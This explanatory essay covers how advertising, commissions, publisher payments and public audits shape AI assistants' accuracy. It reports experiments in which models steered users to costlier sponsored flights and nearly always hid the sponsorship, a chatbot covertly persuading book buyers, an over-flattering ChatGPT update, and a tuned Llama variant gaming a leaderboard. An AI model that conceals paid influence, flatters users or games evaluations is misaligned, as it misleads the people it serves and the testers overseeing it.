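A maker of water filters might offer the company money to make tap water sound slightly riskier than it is. If a subscriber has a 1% chance of noticing the slant in any month, the company can expect to lose $1.52 in future business per subscriber per month, so any larger payment makes slanting profitable. If the chance were 50%, the filter maker would have to offer more than $76. A subscription therefore gives the company a reason to avoid only faults that someone can detect.

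Klein and Leffler concluded that the price has to stay well above cost, because a seller with no profit to lose has no reason to behave. Competition that cut the margin from $8 to $1 would save subscribers money but would lower the filter maker's price to 19 cents. Subscribers also can't see the margin, and someone who uses a $20 plan heavily may cost the company more than $20 to serve.

An assistant's maker earns very little from each user who pays nothing. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and was earning $1 billion a year from advertising by the end of August. That is roughly $1 a year per user, or 8 cents a month. By the same arithmetic, a user's future custom is worth about $1.60, and the filter maker could outbid it with 2 cents a month. These estimates leave out the chance that a free user will later subscribe,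 and they spread the revenue over many people who see no ads. Most users pay nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%.

The formula assumes that customers never talk to anyone, but one person who proves that answers are slanted can drive away thousands who noticed nothing. Suppose outside testers have a 5% chance each month of exposing the slant, and a fifth of subscribers would then leave. This adds 0.05 × 0.2 × $152 = $1.52 to the deterrent, doubling it even if subscribers get no better at noticing the slant themselves.

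A more awkward objection is that subscribers may be paying for agreement. If 2% of them would cancel after an answer that contradicted something they believed, an accurate but unwelcome answer costs the company $3.04, while a pleasing error that 1% would notice costs $1.52. The company then has a financial reason to flatter subscribers, even without advertisers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

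Business customers may be better than ordinary readers at enforcing accuracy. A law firm that cites a court case its assistant invented will probably learn of the error from the judge. If such firms provide most of the revenue and everyone gets the same model, ordinary readers benefit from the firms' checks. They won't benefit on questions that no business customer asks, such as whether the water is safe in one part of a town.

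### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard in October 2024 that advertising was a "last resort" and tended to set a company's interests against its users'. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) recalled the remark shortly before the ads arrived. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the rules of the test, which began in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the Free and Go plans see ads, while those on more expensive plans don't. The ads are labeled and kept separate from the answer. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see anyone's conversations, and that, during the test, ads would not appear near politics or health. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

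By October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collected their official statements as of May:

| Product | Advertising | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the Free and Go plans | Ads don't influence answers |
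| Google's AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries within the overview | Google's existing ad auctions choose them |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation helps select the ad |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Conversations may shape ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings | Advertisers cannot pay to appear there |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placement |

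Qiu and Mei found no official documents describing paid ads in Google's separate Gemini app, and no company that admitted to auctioning space inside the text of an answer. Academics have already designed such auctions, including some in which advertisers bid to influence each successive word.

OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is partly technical. EconoTimes reports that one process chooses the ad and another writes the reply, and that an ad failure doesn't delay the reply. The ad software reads the conversation, but OpenAI says the advertiser has no effect on the answer. This is a sensible barrier against the filter maker's offer.

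Keeping ads separate from answers doesn't remove the company's own interest in what the answers say. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now charge by the click or aim at an outcome such as a sale, so OpenAI earns more from conversations that leave people ready to buy. If two versions of a model are equally popular but one steers more chats towards products, that version will earn more, even though no advertiser has paid for any of its answers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes this argument with the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads can explore stress and habits, while one with ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic adds that even clearly separate ads reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer.

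Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, since it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It can also change this policy, and it promises only to be open about its reasons if it does. OpenAI argues that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a plan, and that its measures of trust haven't fallen. The first argument is strong. The second shows that people still trust ChatGPT, but not that it is trustworthy, because a slant that nobody notices wouldn't change those measures.

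A company that offers both a free plan with ads and a premium plan without them may also profit from keeping the free answers somewhat worse, for instance by searching fewer pages. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of such companies, points out that improving the free plan gives premium customers a better alternative and may reduce what they will pay to avoid ads.

When a company funds its assistant from another line of business, its incentives depend on that business. A user who leaves Google over a bad AI answer also takes away the advertising revenue from their searches, so Google has more to lose from being caught slanting answers than the assistant's own income suggests. But if a company has many products, its assistant will often have to relay news about the company or its rivals, and the company may be tempted to slant that news even if nobody pays it to.

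### Do ads change the answers?

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities. For a product x, a user u, a context c and an intervention π, such as a paid campaign, it is

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

or how much likelier the product is to turn up with the campaign than without it. To measure this in ChatGPT, a tester could put the same questions to matched free accounts with ads on and off, before and after a company starts advertising. That would miss any slant OpenAI had trained into the model for everybody, which would show up only in a comparison between versions.

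The available counts don't amount to such a test. Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026) reports that SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88% of advertisers weren't cited in the answer beside their ad. That is what we'd expect if the separation works, but nobody knows how many of the other 12% would have been cited without paying.

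Advertising in the text that a model reads can change its answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that in a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians, a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the drug from 35% to 47.6%. The advertised drug may sometimes have been a reasonable choice, but the ad was no reason to choose it more often. Retrieval carries the same risk because many web pages contain ads. If the software doesn't remove them, an advertiser can influence the answer without paying the assistant's company.

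Commissions are more tempting than ads beside the answer because the money depends directly on what the assistant recommends. A 3% commission on a $600 flight is $18, far more than the $1.52 that honesty is worth in the earlier example. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that paid commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64% of the time and to users who seemed poorer 49% of the time.

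The experiment shows that a company would need only a sentence or two of instructions to get this result, and that the model would often help to hide it. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsored flights less often than most, failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. These models were following a hint from the company that deployed them, so the experiment doesn't show that any assistant on sale behaves this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with 12 models and found that a short request for a table comparing the options removed most of the sponsored recommendations, though this only helps people who think to ask.

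*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether people notice sponsorship. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
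| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Position alone made little difference, but persuasive prose produced a rate nearly three times the search engine's. Labels lowered the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be chance. The results support keeping paid material out of the answer's text and suggest that labeling it is a poor substitute.

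They also allow a rough check on the 1% in the repeated-sale example. When the chatbot hid its purpose, 14.6% of people reported any bias. If all of them cancelled, the lost custom would be about $22. But by the paper's figures, roughly 10% also reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion raised suspicion by only about five percentage points, or $7.60 in lost custom. The rate among real subscribers is probably lower, because the researchers asked people directly whether they had noticed anything, and few subscribers will ask themselves that. For slanted news it is probably lower still, because readers can judge a book recommendation by reading the book and have no equally easy way to check news.

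### Which sites keep AI crawlers out

Publishers pay for the reporting that assistants relay, and they used to get visitors in return. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen showed that Google's AI summaries now prevent many of those visits. Many publishers have responded by telling AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, to stay away. They list the unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary.

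*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Popularity doesn't explain the difference, because most of the misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains barred no AI crawler.

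Some crawlers collect text for training, and others fetch pages while an assistant is answering. The second kind matters more for current news. By May 2025, 45% of reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages during answers, but no more than 5% of misinformation sites did. If a crawler obeyed all these requests, misinformation sites would make up about 26% of the sites it could still read, up from 17% of all working sites in the study. The real web has a different mix of sites, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

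Some sites refuse to send pages to AI crawlers, whatever their robots.txt files contain. When the researchers' program identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused it. So the big gap between the groups is in what sites request, which mainly affects companies that comply. A company would therefore get a better pool of sources by ignoring robots.txt.

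An assistant can drop low-rated sites from its results, but that doesn't replace the missing reports. If a town's only newspaper blocks the crawler, the assistant may find a rewrite on a site that allows crawling, which makes source laundering more likely. The study didn't examine assistants' answers, so how often this happens is unknown. The risk still gives AI companies a practical reason to pay publishers, apart from fairness or copyright.

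### How the payment schemes work

The oldest arrangement is the licensing deal, in which an AI company pays a publisher a set sum for several years' access. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, signed in May 2024, was worth over $250 million across five years, according to News Corp's own *Wall Street Journal*. The two sides bargain over the price, which favors publishers with a large archive, a famous name and the means to sue. An exclusive deal can be worth more because it keeps material from the AI company's rivals. A village paper has none of these advantages, although it may be the only outlet with information about the local water.

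Perplexity's Comet Plus, a subscription launched in August 2025, costs readers $5 a month, and Perplexity promised publishers 80% of that. Publishers earn money when people visit their pages, when Perplexity cites those pages in an answer, and when its software agent uses them to carry out a task. If a subscriber accounted for 200 such uses in a month, each would be worth 2 cents to publishers.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, introduced pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A publisher sets one price per request. A crawler that requests a page receives the price first and must agree to pay before it can read the page, so the assistant has to judge the page's value from a name and a snippet. The publisher earns the same amount however useful the page turns out to be.

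Really Simple Licensing is a standard format for stating licensing terms, launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo and others. A site adds its terms to its robots.txt file and can ask for a fee per crawl, a fee each time its content contributes to an answer, or only a credit. A collective body negotiates for its members, as music societies do for songwriters, and this should help small publishers most. Like robots.txt, the format relies on voluntary compliance, so it can't make a company pay.

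In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, publishers set their terms and AI companies choose what to license. Microsoft reports how much of the material the companies used, and that amount determines the payment.

None of these schemes pays directly for accuracy. When sources are paid by use, their earnings depend on how the assistant selects them. If it favours sources with good track records, accurate publishers earn more, but if it favours pages that match the wording of a question, publishers will write those. A local paper might also spend $400 sending a reporter to the laboratory, while another site rewrites the story for a few cents. If the assistant uses the rewrite, that site gets the 2 cents. Paying the local paper would require tracing the claim back to its origin, as in the provenance tracing that Forethought proposes.

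A scheme could reward accuracy by holding back part of each payment for, say, three months, and cancelling that part if the claim proved false and the publisher hadn't corrected it. This would give publishers something to lose, as Klein and Leffler's argument requires. But someone would have to rule on disputed claims, and they would face the same accusations of bias as NewsGuard, with each ruling also deciding whether a publisher received the withheld money.

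Another approach uses subscriptions that readers already have. Google announced in December 2025 that it would highlight links from a reader's own news subscriptions, first in the Gemini app and later in its AI search results. The reader pays the publisher, and the assistant only has to recognise the subscription. If the resident subscribes to the local paper, its report on the southern districts becomes easier to find, with no deal between that paper and an AI company. This approach rewards outlets that keep readers for years, whether by being right or by telling them what they want to hear. An assistant that relies on a reader's subscriptions will favour the outlets that reader has already chosen.

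### Does paying a source buy it prominence?

How an assistant's company pays a source affects whether it has a reason to favour or neglect that source. Under a fixed-fee licensing deal, each further use of the partner's pages costs nothing, so the company has a reason to use them heavily to get its money's worth. Favouritism is therefore more of a concern with these deals. Under pay-per-crawl, neglect is more likely because the company pays for each use. At 1 cent a page, an answer that reads 20 paid pages costs 20 cents, and 40 such answers use up the whole $8 monthly margin on a subscriber. The company would save money by reading free pages instead, which include rewrites and most misinformation sites.

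The evidence on favouritism is thin. OpenAI's partners were prominent in the audit by Minici and colleagues, but that could reflect better access to their pages. A researcher could measure a deal's effect by tracking an outlet's share of citations in two assistants, one from the company that signed the deal and one from a company that didn't. If the share rises from 2% to 5% in the first and from 2% to 3% in the second, the deal probably accounts for about two points of the three-point rise. To separate favouritism from access, the researcher would look only at questions for which the first assistant had fetched the outlet's page both before and after the deal. If a larger share of those answers cited the page after the deal, better access couldn't be the reason.

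Citing partners more often may even improve the average answer, since most partners are established news organisations. However, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that licensing did not ensure accurate citation of a partner's articles. A deal also creates a conflict of interest when a partner reports on the company that pays it. Goldman's novice would want to know about that conflict before weighing the report. An assistant could disclose it by putting "paid partner" beside the link.

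## Public tests and the track record of assistants

In an end-to-end audit, testers ask an assistant a question as a reader would, then judge the finished answer. This covers every step between the source and the reader, whereas a test of citations or of source choice covers only one. Such audits are also the closest thing assistants have to the track records that Goldman's novice could use.

### What the broadcasters found

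The best-known audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC led the research. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to just over 3,000 answers. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

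Journalists judged each answer without knowing which assistant had produced it. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the wording of quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited pages support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- whether it adds value judgements that the cited source doesn't contain
- whether it gives a non-expert enough context

On each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant that the error could materially mislead a reader. The last column below leaves out misquotations. Including them raises the overall figure for accuracy to 20%.

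| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini came last overall because of poor sourcing, including answers with no links, though it had the fewest serious factual errors. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a serious sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%. The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the problem by adding "45% of the time", because an answer without links can still be correct.

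Results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, including Copilot, in an answer that also gave the date he died.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act and AI companies to give them more control over their work. Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find problems the journalists missed. A more serious weakness is that every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the failures into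 38 types, gives an example from Georgia. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. The request probably prompted this bad reasoning.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. The share of answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) in that test to 37% (of 237) in the new one. That drop is unlikely to be chance, though the fall in serious accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The second set of questions may have been easier because fewer concerned breaking news, as coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing questions early. But the first test used mostly paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may have made the improvement look smaller.

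These figures are now old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the results came out that October. The EBU hoped to repeat the work on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 45% figure in July 2026.

### Finding the original article

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a narrower test from February 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The team had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

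Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

Partnerships with publishers made no consistent difference. *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified best. The *San Francisco Chronicle* also had a deal with OpenAI through its owner, Hearst, yet ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts, without giving a link.

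The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, declined to answer less often than their free counterparts, so they gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. As with refusals on news questions, whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The 60% figure measures how reliably the tools credit the right publisher, which any system that pays or rates publishers by their use in answers would need to know. It is not an error rate for news questions, because people rarely ask an assistant where an excerpt came from.

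### Why error rates on voting differ

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, news reports gave very different figures for how often assistants misinform voters. NPR covered the subject in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported error rates "as high as 48 percent" in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, which is the worst result rather than the average.

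Most of the other figures come from four organisations. Of these, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, gives the clearest account of its method. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes ISD's test of six models in June. For each of ten states, the team wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. It asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Seven analysts then compared the models' answers to the ordinary questions with full answers that researchers had already compiled from official sources.

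The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the largest test. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that the test had covered 151,872 answers from seven assistants on 63 races by late October. In a third test, described in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs. The fourth, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, repeated an earlier test in three states.

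| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Any fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD (English) | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| IFPG (October) | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD (English) | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| IFPG (October) | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
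| States United (2026 retest) | Factual error | 0% |

Much of the spread comes from how each test defines failure. When ISD and IFPG both count outdated or inaccurate answers about how to vote, their rates are within two points of each other, although they tested different assistants in different months. Forum AI, whose 90% is at the high end, counts an answer as a failure if it falls short on any of three criteria. If 36% of answers failed on accuracy, 60% on bias and 60% on sources, independently of each other, only 0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 10%, would pass all three.

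Results also depend on which questions a test asks. IFPG's 13.9% covers questions about voting logistics. The rate for all of IFPG's voter questions was 5.1%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a comparison of news coverage that language models wrote. ISD deliberately chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so its figures probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole.

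Averages also depend on which assistants a test includes. In IFPG's test on voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story. If all seven assistants answered equally often, the other four would average about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Grok did worst in Forum AI's test, with errors in nearly 52% of its election answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Neither IFPG nor States United is reported to have tested Grok.

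ISD's ranking partly agrees with IFPG's. ISD judged 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With 150 answers each, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could be due to chance, but Claude's gap from both is too large for that. The average across all six models was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, so a single score for each assistant would hide the drop from Spanish-language readers, whom it affects most.

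Which answers count as harmless is also debatable. De la Fuente and colleagues write that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. That figure excludes incomplete answers, which their coding rules define as ones that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. With those included, the figure is nearer 29%.

CyberScoop reports that in the States United retest, factual error rates for both models had fallen to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website. The sample may have been very small, since 88.9% is eight ninths. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in news audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

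Finally, testers don't always get the answers that voters would get. ISD reached five of its six models through APIs, the connections software developers use, which may lack the public apps' search settings and election safeguards. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models this way in 2024, a Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use that product. The objection is fair if the result is counted in the record of Meta's public assistant, but weaker if voters use the same model through other companies' apps.

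Someone deciding whether to use an assistant needs to know how it compares with whatever they would use instead. NPR's test made that comparison for foreign propaganda, and a voter would need the same comparison for registration deadlines.

### Tests for loyalty, flattery and overconfidence

A factual audit can miss an assistant that is accurate on most subjects but favours its maker or agrees with whoever is asking. To catch this, Forethought proposes "epistemic virtue evals", which are open tests of several such qualities, with regular public rankings.

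To test an assistant's loyalty to its maker, a tester writes pairs of scenarios that are identical except for a name. In one, the maker has hidden a fault from its customers, and in the other a rival has. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the assistant calls the conduct serious 60 times when the rival did it and 48 times when its maker did. The useful information is in the pairs where the verdict changed, say 16 that were harsher on the rival and four on the maker. If the name made no difference, a split at least that lopsided against the rival would occur about 0.6% of the time.

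The test for flattery changes the user's opinion instead of the company. One user writes that the water company is obviously lying, another writes that it is obviously right, and both ask the same question about the evidence. The assistant should give both users the same assessment. Its tone can reasonably differ, so the tester has to score the conclusion separately from the tone.

Calibration concerns how well stated confidence matches results. If an assistant gives a claim a probability p, and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't, a common penalty is

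$$(p-o)^2$$

Suppose an assistant gives ten claims a probability of 90% each and seven are true. Its average penalty is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, the same as if it had answered "50%" every time. With 70% for each claim, the penalty would have been 0.21. The scoring rule is "proper", meaning that giving the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. But assistants mostly write "probably" or don't indicate their confidence, so a tester has to turn words into numbers or ask for numbers that ordinary readers never see.

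The most demanding test is for what Forethought calls "pedantic mode". Software extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and checks each against sources. "Tests have come back clean and people may drink from the tap again" would fail if only the northern districts had clean tests, even though it could be read as true. Answers that pass may be longer and duller, so the mode suits legal or medical questions better than casual conversation. Forethought also wants to penalise hedges that hide what an answer commits to, because otherwise an assistant could pass by never committing to anything.

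Forethought expects that most people will never look at such rankings. It is counting on journalists to read them and on developers to use them to improve their assistants, since developers tend to improve what they can measure. That seems more realistic than expecting readers to check rankings before asking a question, since few open citations.

### Daily monitoring, corrections and incidents

A single audit can't distinguish a persistent weakness from a temporary one. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a first attempt to tell the two apart. The British fact-checking charity asked several leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Its first report covers 22 questions.

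Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which is the same kind of error as dropping the word "northern" from a boil-water notice.

If an assistant gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Seventy daily tests will almost certainly catch it. They can also show whether errors are scattered or all come after a certain date, which would suggest that the product changed. But repeating the tests doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from asking few questions. If an assistant does well on 70% of 22 questions, the margin of error for similar questions is about 19 points either way. Testers also need to keep separate records for each subject and place,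 since Stanford HAI reports that assistants' accuracy on emerging news differed substantially by region.

Newspapers add to their own records by printing corrections. The company behind an assistant could do the same with a public log of each confirmed error, its cause, the date of the repair and roughly how many people saw it. The length of such a log would be misleading on its own. Suppose assistant A is wrong in 1% of answers and its maker logs half of the errors, while B is wrong in 2% and its maker logs a tenth. A's log would show five errors per 1,000 answers and B's would show two, so A would look less accurate even though it is wrong half as often.

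Outside checks on the same answers could correct for this. If auditors find 40 errors, and ten of them are among the 100 in the company's log, then the log appears to contain about a quarter of all errors, and the true total would be around 400. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if the auditors and the company tend to miss the same subtle errors, but it would still expose a company that logged very few of its errors.

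Incident databases collect failures that people noticed and reported. They are more useful for finding the causes of errors than for comparing products, because the most popular assistant will appear most often even if it errs least. Full Fact has published lists of chatbot errors that its fact-checkers came across, including Grok's claim that footage of a fire in Glasgow came from Tel Aviv. Reports can lead to fixes. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the group's research with substantially improving Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German.

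### Whose record is it?

A track record predicts an assistant's future behaviour only if the system that produced it is still in use. The language model, search engine, instructions and filters behind the name "ChatGPT" can all change without the name changing, and the EBU's result for ChatGPT was already out of date on the day it was published. At any one time, the name also covers free and paid versions, and software that sends some questions to a slower model.

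Starting again from zero with each version would throw away useful information, since the same company trains, tests and repairs all of them. But newer versions aren't reliably better, as the citation tests of Claude and GPT models showed. A compromise is to let the company's history count as a limited amount of evidence. Suppose its earlier versions were right 90% of the time, and testers treat that as worth 20 answers. If a new version gets 30 of its first 40 right, the estimate is

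$$\frac{30 + 18}{40 + 20} = 0.80$$

compared with 0.75 on the new evidence alone. After 1,000 answers the history hardly matters. For this to work, companies would have to publish a version number that changes whenever the model, the search system or the instructions do, and show it beside each answer.

A company, like a source, can escape its history by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001), models an online community whose members meet repeatedly, can cooperate or cheat each time, and can return under a new name for free. To stop cheats from returning as newcomers, members have to treat all newcomers worse until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation, so no design can spare honest newcomers this treatment while new names are free.

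They consider two remedies. One is to charge for a name, which shuts out poor newcomers along with cheats. The other is to have an authority give each person only one name, checking their identity without revealing it.

Companies that run the best-known assistants have a strong reason to keep the assistants' names. Google renamed Bard as Gemini, and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, but both announced the change, so anyone could link the old record to the new name. Easy name changes are a greater problem among the many small assistants that rent a large company's model. Someone who runs a health assistant that recommends their own supplements can close it after a bad review and open another under a new name the same week. If the record is tied to a registered company, the owner has to register another company to escape it. Tying the record to the people who own and run the company works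 better, but it requires them to give up more privacy.

### Training for the test

Developers improve what testers measure, but if they know the questions, they can raise the score without improving anything else. In April 2025 Meta entered a special variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. The variant ranked second, but the publicly released version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release.

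Testing many variants privately and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if nobody trains on the questions. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and luck moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the best score will be about 20 points above that variant's true level, so a ranking based on it partly reflects luck.

Open tests are the easiest to prepare for. The ODI (Open Data Institute) has released CitizenQuery-UK, an open benchmark of questions about British public services. Anyone can check the questions and repeat the test, but any developer can also train on them. Testers can publish half of their questions and keep the other half secret. If an assistant scores 92% on the public half and 81% on an equally hard secret half, much of the 11-point gap probably comes from preparation. Forethought also suggests changing the methods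 from time to time.

News is useful for public tests because every day it supplies questions whose answers didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Testers can also use ordinary accounts, so a company can't easily give them better service than it gives the public. Neither precaution stops a company from fixing only its assistant's answers to the questions that a newspaper sends it for comment.

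### Registries for software agents

Some developers want to build reputation into the network itself, so that one program can look up another's record before relying on it. The most detailed proposal is ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025 by developers at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It uses Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and nobody can quietly edit. It has three registries:

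- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and links it to a file with the agent's name, the services it offers and the addresses where other programs can reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings from clients. A rating is a number with optional labels, such as the kind of task, and can link to a longer report.
- The *validation registry* stores the verdicts of independent checkers, who might repeat the agent's work or verify a cryptographic proof that a certain program ran.

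A client can withdraw a rating, but the ledger still shows that it existed, which makes it harder for an operator to bury complaints. The Agent Name Service, another proposal from 2025, focuses on identity. It gives agents names backed by certificates, much like those of websites and news publishers, and leaves others to judge the agents' work.

ERC-8004 identities are cheap to register, so an operator can abandon one with a bad record and start again, which is the problem Friedman and Resnick described. The draft standard warns that fake clients can praise an agent, as in any open rating system, and leaves each program to choose whose ratings to count. Identities are also transferable, so an operator can sell an agent with a good record to somebody who intends to exploit it. A program that relies on the record should check when the identity was last transferred.

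Even ratings from real customers are a poor measure of truth. A customer can tell whether an agent booked the right hotel, but someone who asks whether the water is safe usually can't check the answer before the rating is due, and can judge only whether it was quick, pleasant and in line with what they already thought. In the public votes on search assistants, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones.

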